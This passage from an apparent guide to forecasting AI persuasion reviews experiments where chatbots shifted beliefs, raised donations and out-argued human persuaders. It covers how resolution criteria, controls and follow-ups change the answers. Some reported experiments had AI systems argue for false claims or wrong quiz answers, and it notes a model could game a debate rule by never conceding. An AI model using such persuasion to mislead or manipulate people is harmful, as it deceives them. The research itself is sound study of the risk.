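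In the UK study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a group, with some evidence that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, and the main results held. Because so few people dropped out, this assumption could only reduce a ten-point effect to about 9.7 points.

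Dropout was higher in the US election experiment, at 6% (2,306 of 2,457 people finished). Lin and colleagues found no sign that people left the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs at different rates. That supports the comparison between the two AIs, but it doesn't show how the people who left would have responded to either. The software did not save unfinished conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell when people gave up.

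Inattentive participants are a smaller worry. Removing 65 people who failed an attention check changed the American effect only from 2.9 to 3.0 points.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent ten minutes talking with an AI that argued for a candidate can easily see which answer would count as success. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

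In reply, Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments. They also argue that participants eager to please would have reported both more belief in a conspiracy theory and more willingness to post about it, but only belief rose much.

The second reply is not very strong. A participant might politely agree with an AI in private but hesitate to say they would spread a conspiracy theory. But after an AI argued against a theory, even people whose belief had not fallen said they were less willing to share it. The researchers attribute this to caution about posting something that might be false, but people trying to please the researchers would have answered the same way. A signature on an outside website, or a follow-up survey weeks later that does not mention the conversation, protects better against such answers.

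### How long the effect lasts

In the UK study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month among the people who answered both surveys, so an initial shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. In the American election experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days, according to a referee's summary in the reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

The two studies measured persistence differently. Lin and colleagues tested whether people whose views shifted more on the day were still further from their starting point at the follow-up. Costello and colleagues, who borrowed this method for their Kirk experiment, warn that it doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because something else could influence both the same-day and follow-up answers. A question about lasting persuasion should require a comparison between the original groups.

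One follow-up also can't show how much of an effect will remain later. If a ten-point shift falls to four points after a month and keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, it will be about 0.04 points at six months. If the loss stops after the first month, the shift will still be four points. The one-month result fits both patterns, so the six-month effect is still uncertain enough to forecast.

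The latest conspiracy experiments tested whether the effect spread to other beliefs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a gunman hiding on his property. Participants who had talked with the debunking AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment's follow-up concerned an attack on a Michigan church, and the AI had no detectable effect on belief (0.5 points lower, with a confidence interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). The AI did lower a general measure of conspiracy belief by 3.3 points a month later. However, there was some evidence that whether people returned for this follow-up depended on their group and their beliefs.

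Because these results are mixed, someone who wrote the resolution criteria after seeing them could choose the answer. The results also don't show whether the original belief stayed lower, because a lasting change of mind about Kirk's death need not affect what someone thinks about a church in Michigan. A forecasting question about durability should use the same survey item both times.

Durability is even harder to measure when the AI has misled people. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims right after the experiment, which brought belief below its starting level. This was the right thing to do, but it meant they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

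### People who can walk away

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that researchers paid the participants to talk with a chatbot. A referee of the election paper pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with one may be unusually open to new arguments, and that voters in a real campaign are distracted and cynical.

Participants in the UK study could stop after two turns and still receive the full fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting enough to continue. But they had already set aside time for a paid survey, and the alternative to chatting was more survey questions. Voters at home, who could watch television instead, might not stay as long.

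The researchers largely concede the point about the size of the effect outside a survey. In response to the referee, Lin and colleagues added a warning that getting voters to talk to a campaign chatbot would be a major challenge, especially the opposition supporters who respond most. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the UK study, likewise wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that it remains unclear to what extent people would have such conversations voluntarily. All eight strategies in the petition experiments worked about equally well, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle for a campaign may be getting people to engage at all.

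Suppose a campaign offers its chatbot to 100,000 voters, 2% of them finish a conversation, and those who finish move ten points on average, as participants did in the laboratory. If nobody else moves, the average shift among everyone offered the chatbot is 0.2 points. The laboratory result would be correct, but a forecaster who applied it to all 100,000 voters would overestimate the shift by a factor of 50.

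Researchers could measure the smaller number directly by sending a link to a random half of a list of voters and later surveying both halves, including the people who ignored the link. This experiment would fully answer the objection, but it is very expensive. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average shift of 0.2 points takes about 245,000 people in each half. A campaign could raise the 2% by putting the chatbot somewhere people already spend time, which would make the shift easier to detect.

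The objection therefore rules out using belief-shift studies to predict election results. It is much weaker against claims about capability, such as the claim that AI can change the minds of people who listen to it. A forecasting question about capability can rely on paid participants as long as its wording specifies them.

### Choosing an outcome and a follow-up date

The outcome should follow from the claim. The table gives a starting point for four common ones.

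| Claim | Outcome | Control | When to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can change minds | Rating by people who disagreed at the start | AI chat on a neutral topic | Same day and one month |
| AI can make people believe falsehoods | Rated belief in a specific false claim | AI chat on a neutral topic | Same day, before the correction |
| AI can get people to act | Completed action on an outside website | AI chat on a neutral topic | Within a week |
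| AI changes opinion among the public | Average rating of everyone offered the AI | People not offered it | One month after the offer |

Some further rules apply to all four:

- Name one outcome that decides the question. If several count, some study will probably find an effect on at least one of them.
- Ask for the strongest outcome that researchers are likely to measure before the deadline. A question about vaccinations is more interesting than one about ratings, but it is useless if nobody runs the study.
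- State the threshold in points against a named control. "Half of the effect remains" can be true of an initial shift of one point.
- Require the same question, put to the same people, at the follow-up. Set a minimum share who must return, and say how the analysis should treat those who don't.
- Use one month if the aim is to compare a result with existing studies, and six months if the aim is to learn whether anything lasts.
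- Leave time for publication. The UK researchers finished collecting data in May 2025 and posted their results that July, but Lin and colleagues' American experiment ended in November 2024 and appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. A question with a six-month follow-up should therefore stay open for at least 20 months after the experiment is likely to start.

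## Choosing the human comparison

In December 2025 the news article *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* reported that chatbots had fallen far short of superhuman persuasiveness. The article was about the large UK belief-shift study, which had no human persuaders, so the data could not show whether the AI was more or less persuasive than a skilled person.

Besides the human comparators' job title, the criteria need to specify how researchers choose them, what they pay them, how much notice they give them, and whether they can practise in the format of the test. For example, a question might ask whether AI is more persuasive than professional fundraisers. A fundraiser who gets a flat fee and first sees the topic when the chat opens will probably do worse than the same fundraiser with a week to prepare and a large prize for winning, so an AI could win under the first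 conditions and lose under the second.

The kind of expertise matters too. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 participants that compared political messages by GPT-4 with messages by human persuasion experts. GPT-4 rivaled the experts overall and beat them on some issues. But someone can be good at writing one message for thousands of readers and mediocre at answering a single person's objections as they come up, or the reverse.

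### Five groups of human persuaders

The best evidence so far comes from the four studies that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, because they put several kinds of people through the same test. The studies include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three studies, each listener exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software assigned the partner at random when the listener arrived, and nobody told the listener whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The outcome was the average of three ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

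The AI side included several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The researchers told each model to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the UK study. The table shows the AI's lead over each human group, measured as the attitude shift the AI produced minus the shift the group produced.

| Human group | Who they were | AI's lead (points) |
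|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | People from Prolific, an online panel for research | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Debaters from world championships | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | Elite debaters who had trained against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised live for hours and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The coached debaters also had a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead by only half a point, whereas picking laypeople by tournament instead of at random narrowed it by 2.6 points. A question writer who wants a demanding human comparison should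 therefore focus more on how researchers select the humans than on how they train them.

The professional canvassers moved participants 6.9 points compared with the control group, but the AI's lead over them was about the same as its lead over the tournament winners, who were amateurs. This is a little surprising, because the canvassers had had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, earned £140 an hour, and received the issues a week ahead. One explanation is that the tournament selected people who were good at persuading strangers online, while the canvassers had presumably learned by talking. If so, the study tested the canvassers in an unfamiliar medium, and "AI beats professional canvassers" applies only to typed conversations until someone repeats the test in speech.

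The researchers describe these people only as the most prepared, incentivized and expert they "could recruit". The AI's leads don't represent the best AI either, because they are averages over several models and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did better than the others. A question about the best available AI would need the figure for that model alone.

Between 3.5% and 5.0% of listeners in each study dropped out after meeting their partner. In the first two studies, fewer left the AI and control groups than the human groups, which could distort the comparison. To check this, the researchers assumed that the extra people who stayed with the AI had given it its most favourable results. They removed those results until both groups had lost the same share, and the AI was still ahead.

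### Asking for money

The fourth study measured real donations instead of ratings. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

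Compared with the control group, listeners gave 17.2 pence more after talking with the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The difference of 10.8 pence has a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The AI got more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave also gave more.

The listeners donated real money, but the researchers had just given it to them, and they could lose at most £1. The researchers call the behaviour low-stakes and say that results may differ for large or recurring donations. The firm's earlier donors gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can take over a charity's fundraising would need a study with donations of that size.

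### One study under five criteria

Before the results came out, a question writer could reasonably have used any criterion in the next table to define "AI is more persuasive than humans".

| Criterion | Result | Resolution | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead over laypeople | 8.2 points ahead of random laypeople | Yes | Nothing in these data |
| A lead of at least 5 points over experts | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters | No | Using the canvassers (5.9) |
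| At least twice the experts' effect | 12.8 points, against 6.9 for canvassers | No | Using donations (17.2 against 6.4) |
| A lead at matched speed and length | 0.0 points ahead of coached debaters | No | Probably, using random laypeople |
| A larger effect than every individual tested | None of 275 people had an estimated effect as large | Yes | Requiring a statistically clear lead over each person |

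For the same conversations, two criteria resolve Yes and three resolve No. A 90% forecast on "AI will out-persuade humans" would therefore get a Brier score of either 0.01 or 0.81, depending on which criterion the question used.

Resolution is especially uncertain at the five-point threshold. The AI's lead over elite debaters is 4.6 points when Hackenburg and colleagues pool their studies, but 6.0 when they analyse the studies separately. Both analyses are legitimate, since the separate ones follow the preregistered plan and the pooled one uses more data. A question that names elite debaters can therefore resolve either way unless it also names the analysis. The estimated lead over canvassers is high enough for a Yes, but its confidence interval runs from 4.3 to 7.5, so a question that requires the whole interval to lie above five resolves No.

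For the AI to be twice as persuasive as a human group, its lead has to be as large as the group's whole effect. Against the canvassers, that means a lead of 6.9 points. The measured lead was 5.9, so the question resolves No, but 6.9 lies inside the confidence interval, so the data don't show that the AI fell short of double. For donations, the ratio is 2.7, well above double, but it is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. If their true effect was 12.8 pence, the AI's 17.2 is only a third more, and if it was one penny, the AI did 17 times as well. Ratios are unreliable whenever the humans' effect might be close to zero, and a threshold in points avoids this problem.

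Beating every individual is in one way the strictest of the five comparisons, because a few ordinary persuaders among the 275 should look excellent by luck, and the AI has to beat them too. But the strictness also depends on how the researchers estimated each person's effect. Their main statistical model includes a term for the individual persuader, and models of this kind pull individual estimates towards the average, which makes an outstanding person harder to detect.

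There is also little data on each canvasser. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or about 53 for each of the 19 canvassers. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate for one canvasser is uncertain by almost seven points either way, which is more than the AI's average lead over the group. A question that requires a clear win over each canvasser would therefore need far more conversations, and it would probably resolve No for lack of data even if the AI was better than all of them.

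### Matching speed and length

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the coached debaters' averages of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, it only tied with the debaters.

Holding the length down was harder than it sounds, because the models only loosely obeyed an instruction to write short messages. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

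Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 55 words halfway through the study. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 55) / 0.5 = 47 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies. The method matches the average length but not the length of each message, so some conversations had longer AI messages than a debater would have written. If a question specifies only "at matched length", it is unclear whether matching the average is enough.

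The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Listeners also enjoyed the conversation somewhat less and found the partner more humanlike. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted almost perfectly how much listeners changed their views, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people.

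That is good evidence, though not proof, that the AI wins by supplying more information. The groups differed in many ways besides the number of claims. The researchers randomized only the pair of limits, and they applied both together, so these data don't show whether a fast AI with short messages would have kept its lead.

Clark calls the limits "artificial constraints", and there is a good case against requiring them. People who open a chatbot get one that answers at full speed and without a length limit. If a forecast is about how AI will affect public opinion, slowing the AI down removes part of that effect. Chess is a useful precedent, because computers beat champions with the same time on the clock and nobody made them consider fewer moves.

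But chess limits each player's time, whereas these studies limited the number of turns. Each side had to wait for the other, and a conversation could last at most ten turns. A debater who wrote 51 words per turn couldn't catch up with an AI that wrote several times as many. With a time limit and no strict turns, the debater could at least have sent more messages. One compromise is to give both sides the same number of minutes and set no other limits.

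The case for matching is strongest when the claim is about skill. Some people who predict superhuman persuasion mean an AI that understands its listener better than any person could, or finds words that nobody else would. An AI that wins because it can type 37 facts in 15 minutes is also impressive, but less alarming. The matched comparison separates skill from this advantage in volume, and so far it shows no sign of superior skill against the best-prepared debaters.

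The tie may still understate what AI can do under the limits. The models had instructions to persuade with information, a strategy that benefits from space. A different strategy might work better in 51 words, and developers could train a model for short messages. The tie is therefore best read as a result for these models with these instructions. Even under the limits, the AI would probably remain more persuasive than ordinary people. The limits reduced its lead over coached debaters by about 4.1 points. If they reduced its 8.2-point lead over random laypeople by the same amount, about four points would remain.

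Matching matters most for forecasts about voice. A debater who writes 51 words in 92 seconds produces 33 words a minute, while people in conversation speak at something like 150. The human could therefore say far more on a phone call, but an AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from the quantity of information, it should shrink in speech, and the matched result would be a better guide to a voice experiment than the headline one. But the debaters may have been slow because they needed time to think of facts, in which case talking won't help them much. A forecaster should expect a smaller lead in voice than in text, with considerable uncertainty.

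### Matching cost

If an AI and human persuaders are compared on the same budget, the AI has such a large advantage that we may learn little about how persuasive it is. The table compares an AI with canvassers who move people 6.9 points in a 14-minute conversation. The 50-pence cost of an AI conversation, the cost of finding a listener and the wage in the last two rows are all invented.

| Costs counted | Canvasser, per conversation | AI, per conversation | Shift the AI needs to tie |
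|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the study's £140 an hour | £32.67 | £0.50 | 0.1 points |
| Pay at £15 an hour | £3.50 | £0.50 | 1.0 points |
| Pay at £15 an hour, plus £20 to find a willing listener | £23.50 | £20.50 | 6.0 points |

In the first row, the question resolves Yes even if the AI hardly persuades anyone. In the last, the AI has to persuade nearly as well as the canvassers, because both sides spend most of their money on the listener. The measured AI effect of 12.8 points is large enough for a Yes in every row, but with a weaker model the resolution would depend on how costs are counted.

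Training costs raise the same issue. In *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, one of the UK study's researchers says the team matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness with a model they trained on a laptop. If a question counts development costs, that model and a leading company's model will get very different results even when they persuade equally well.

For most claims about capability, it is better to leave out cost and compare AI conversations with human ones. A question about campaigns or scams can include cost, but it should then list which costs count and require a minimum effect per conversation, so that low cost alone can't resolve the question Yes.

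### An advantage that faded

All the AI leads over humans so far are averages over separate conversations on different issues. The first announcements of superpersuasion, in 2025, were based on a quiz experiment which suggests that an AI's lead can depend on how often people have interacted with it.

In February of that year, researchers recruited 1,242 Americans as quiz takers and persuaders. The quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, optical illusions and events over the next two weeks, and earned bonuses for accuracy. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time.

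The humans had a modest incentive. They received £5 for taking part, and the 50 most persuasive, about one in seven, received £10 more. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. "Incentivized human persuaders" accurately describes both these people and debaters competing for £1,000, so a question that uses the phrase should state the sum.

The researchers first reported the result, in May 2025, as showing that language models out-persuade humans with an incentive. Later versions of the paper describe the advantage as dependent on context. Claude's lead was 10.4 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers but only 3.5 when it argued for right ones, and the smaller lead was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed very easy and very hard questions. (There is little room to out-persuade someone who is pointing to the right answer, since even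 the humans succeeded 85% of the time.)

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the AI had a clear lead over humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Overall, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and followed human persuaders 59.3% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, so they had not randomly assigned quiz takers to one or the other. A question that requires random assignment to an AI or a human could use the Claude result but not the DeepSeek one.

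The models' advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point with each question, so it was about four points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began about seven points ahead and lost 0.8 per question, so its lead was gone by the tenth. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. The forecast question "Is AI more persuasive than a person?" would therefore resolve Yes for DeepSeek on the first quiz question and No on the tenth.

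Most of the decline came from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed it less afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. Those who had done the same with a human persuader hardly changed. This suggests that people learned to distrust the AI, but the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and people who know enough to spot a wrong answer might be harder to persuade anyway. An AI that never argued for anything false might show no decline.

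The 2026 experiments don't settle whether the same thing happens in political conversations. Listeners in the first three studies could take part up to five times, on a different issue each time, and the main analysis adjusts for how many conversations they had already completed. But it makes the same adjustment for AI and human partners, so it can't show whether the AI's advantage shrinks with repetition. This is a serious gap for forecasts about AI companions or assistants, which people use every day. A question about them should require several conversations between the same listener and the same persuader, and resolve on the last one.

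### Revisions to the 2026 paper

Hackenburg and colleagues have also revised their paper. The June version's reference list titles the accompanying data "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". In the November version, the data and the paper share a longer title ending in "in text-based dialogue". The longer title fits the evidence better because every conversation was typed.

According to the June abstract, AI was "more than 3x" as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, but the estimates in the results section, 17.2 and 6.4 pence, give a ratio of 2.7. A question about whether AI raised at least three times as much would therefore resolve Yes based on the abstract but No based on the results. The November version keeps "more than 3x" and gives a donation figure of 14.7 points. A question about donations should name the version that counts and the two groups to compare, and set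 its threshold as a difference in pence rather than a multiple.

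## Debate wins and online argument scores as proxies

Debate wins and online argument scores are only proxies for persuasion. A debater, for example, can win without changing anyone's mind. These proxies are usually cheaper than measuring listeners' opinions, which took hundreds of human persuaders and almost 7,000 listeners in one comparison of AI with skilled people. They also produce results that sound decisive, such as a winner or a percentile.

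### Four ways to win a debate

Suppose two teams debate whether a city should ban cars from its centre, in front of three judges and 100 listeners. Before the debate, 60 listeners support the ban and 40 oppose it. Afterwards, 55 support it and 45 oppose it. Two of the three judges vote for the team defending the ban, because that team answered more of its opponents' points.

| Rule for winning | Result | Winner |
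|---|---|---|
| Judges' vote | 2 to 1 | Team for the ban |
| Audience vote at the end | 55 to 45 | Team for the ban |
| Larger swing in the audience | Net 5 listeners moved against the ban | Team against the ban |
| Opponent concedes | Neither team conceded | Nobody |

If an AI had argued against the ban, the question "Will an AI win this debate?" would resolve Yes under one rule and No under the other three. Of the four, the swing comes closest to measuring an attitude shift, but it has no control group and favors whichever side starts with fewer supporters. Here the team for the ban could gain at most 40 listeners, while the team against it could gain 60.

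In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, the first fully autonomous debating system, argued for subsidizing preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Support for the subsidies fell from 79% of the audience to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Project Debater's side still had twice as many supporters at the end, but Natarajan won because the organizers scored the debate by the change in audience opinion.

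Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) explain in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that Project Debater searched a huge collection of texts for relevant claims, grouped them by theme and turned them into short speeches for a lay audience. They object that no tournament has ever used its debate format. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) describe the system as promising but not as good as human experts.

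### Newer debating systems

Roush and colleagues built a successor called DeepDebater for American policy debate, a school and college format that has eight speeches and relies heavily on quoted evidence. They call it superpersuasive based on two tests. In one, five debate coaches rated the quality of three of its arguments at 4.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for three human-written arguments. In the other, DeepDebater played 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases and won 17, with Google's Gemini as the judge. With so few rounds, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 62% to 97%. Neither test measured whether listeners changed their opinions.

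Another experiment shows that two ways of judging who won a debate can give very different results. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes 192 debates on government intervention between 13 students and nine AI set-ups, which used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 online workers read pairs of excerpts and picked the more persuasive debater.

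The nine AI set-ups took the top nine places in the online workers' ranking. In the ranking by formal wins, first place went to a student the workers had ranked 15th, and the workers' top two came 13th and 14th. The order is uncertain, because the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Each AI also decided whether it had conceded, so the formal ranking partly measures willingness to admit defeat. A developer could make a model unbeatable under this rule by training it never to concede.

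The workers' ranking isn't a measure of attitude change either. They judged which debater seemed more persuasive, and nobody asked whether their own views had moved. (AI's later win over elite debaters is stronger evidence because it rests on listeners' own ratings.)

### The GPT-4 debate experiment

The most widely quoted figure about AI in debates comes from an experiment that measured opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans online between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, arguing an assigned side of a topic such as whether students should wear uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

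In half of the 600 debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with participants who debated a human without this information, those who debated GPT-4 with it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards (95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%). For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, but the interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so it may have been no more persuasive than an ordinary online worker.

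Salvi and colleagues also give the main result as a share: GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, when the two were not equally persuasive. This is easy to mistake for GPT-4's win rate against its opponents. The comparison is in fact between separate debates, one in which GPT-4 tried to persuade a participant and one in which a human did. The figure is also the same estimate as the 81.2%, because an 81.2% rise means an odds ratio of 1.812:

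1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

A question that requires two independent findings can't count both. Converting the confidence interval the same way gives a range from 56% to 72%.

Leaving out ties matters because two people can easily move by the same amount on a five-point scale. If 40% of comparisons are ties, GPT-4 is more persuasive in 0.6 × 0.644 = 39% of all comparisons, and the human is in 21%. "Will AI be more persuasive than humans in most debates?" then resolves No, but a resolver who has seen only the 64.4% will resolve it Yes. If each tie counts as half a win, GPT-4's share is 59%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) drops ties from its win rates but counts them as half a win in its Elo ratings, a ranking method from chess.

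Summaries often omit the condition about ties. The figure appears without it in Scimex's news summary *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* and in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a journal article about medical advice.

### Converting odds to probability

The 81.2% is a rise in odds, so it doesn't mean that 81.2% more people agreed. To find the new probability, convert the baseline to odds, multiply by the odds ratio and convert back. If p is the baseline probability and r is the odds ratio:

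new probability = r × p / (1 − p + r × p)

Suppose 30% of people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.812 gives odds of 0.777, which is a probability of 0.777 / 1.777 = 43.7%. The table applies the same odds ratio to other baselines.

| Agree after debating a human | Agree after debating GPT-4 | Misreading: 81.2% more people |
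|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 43.7% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 108.7% |

With a 30% baseline, a question about whether at least half of participants will agree with the AI should resolve No, but a resolver who makes the mistake in the last column will resolve it Yes.

The odds also don't show which way people moved. In the 2024 working paper, which covered the first 820 participants, Salvi and colleagues report that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point gap comes from people hardening their views against a human. The researchers suggest that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing for their assigned side. On a 0 to 100 scale, the gap would be nine points and the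 shift towards GPT-4 only 3.5, so a forecast with a five-point threshold would resolve Yes if it measured the gap and No if it measured the shift.

GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans wrote more. Its lead therefore can't have come from writing more text, whereas the volume of text seems to explain much of AI's lead over experts in 2026.

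*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in the published comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect, rose from 0.04 to 0.07. A question about whether personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, at the usual cutoff of 0.05, would have resolved Yes in 2025 but No after the correction in September 2026. The main comparison with humans still stands.

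None of this uncertainty appears in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025), a news article about the experiment. A question that relied on media reports of superhuman persuasion could have resolved Yes on that headline, even though the humans in the experiment were online workers with four minutes to write an opening.

### Scores from r/ChangeMyView

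People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster acknowledges it with a delta (Δ) (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*). Deltas are better evidence of persuasion than a judge's vote because they come from the person whose view changed. But the posters have asked to be challenged, which most people never do, and a delta doesn't record how far their view moved. To earn deltas for an AI, researchers also have to post its replies to real people, and one group caused an outcry by doing so covertly.

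OpenAI used to report a score that avoided this problem. For the system card (safety report) of its o1 model, it had models write replies to posts from the forum. Human evaluators then graded the persuasiveness of AI and human replies from 1 to 5, in 3,000 evaluations. A model's percentile was the probability that a random reply from it would get a higher grade than a random human reply. GPT-4o and the o1 models all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

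The percentile compares the models with replies on a forum, many of which may be careless, so it doesn't show that the models are more persuasive than 80% to 90% of people. Suppose 95% of human replies are poor and 5% are excellent. An AI whose replies are all slightly better than the poor ones would reach the 95th percentile, even though every excellent reply is more persuasive. The evaluators also graded how persuasive a reply seemed to them, so the score doesn't show that any poster would have changed their mind. Because two replies can get the same grade, anyone writing a question that uses the percentile has to specify how ties count.

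### AI models as judges and listeners

AI models can also replace the human evaluators, since they are fairly good at predicting which argument people will call persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 56% of the time.

Predicting whether an argument changed someone's mind seems harder. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, each with one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best was GPT-5.5, so the poor results weren't just due to old models.

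In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), however, a model judge's scores distinguished well between arguments that had earned a delta and those that had not. How success was measured may explain part of the difference. A judge that is too generous gets many yes-or-no answers wrong, but its scores can still put the arguments in the right order. A question could therefore use a model judge more safely to rank arguments than to count how many people they persuade.

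Using several model judges doesn't solve the problem, because the models can share the same mistake. When Roush and colleagues had Claude and GPT-4.1 rejudge their 20 debates, DeepDebater's win rate hardly changed. But Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters. In one example from *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), six leading models gave full marks to a debate reply that human annotators failed because it argued for the user's own side.

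Other tests use a model as the listener and measure how far its stated belief moves. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The program ranked first of the six with one ordinary AI listener and second with another. In one conversation about internet censorship, the program moved the listener's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.3.

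Moore and colleagues also built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. The repeating program came last against this listener, which is a more sensible result. But the evidence that the listener resembles people is weak. Another AI model rated its behaviour as humanlike, and the listener was only slightly better than the ordinary ones at reproducing real participants' final beliefs. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that does well against it also persuades more people.

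If these tests measure a general ability to persuade, they should rank models in a similar order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight tests on the same 15 models. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was about 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the same models, the correlation between two general capability benchmarks' rankings was 0.87.

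The winners varied just as much in earlier tests. Small models did best in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) and *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), while *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) reports higher scores for stronger models such as Claude and GPT-4o. These results don't strictly conflict, because the studies tested different models, but a question writer could make almost any model the leader by choosing the test.

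The choice of listener also affects how scores change over time. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research finding that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. An AI's score could therefore fall when researchers update the listener, even if the AI hasn't changed. A question that uses such a test has to specify the exact version of the listener, but companies often retire old versions.

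### When a debate question is worth asking

The table compares the proxies on cost, repeatability, ease of gaming and link to real attitude change. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Proxy | Cost | Repeatability | Ease of gaming | Link to attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges' vote | Medium | Low, since judges and topics vary | Medium, by training for the judges' rules | Weak |
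| Audience swing | Medium | Low, since audiences vary | Medium, by choosing the less popular side | Fairly strong, but no control group |
| Opponent's concession | Low | Medium | Very easy, by never conceding | Weak |
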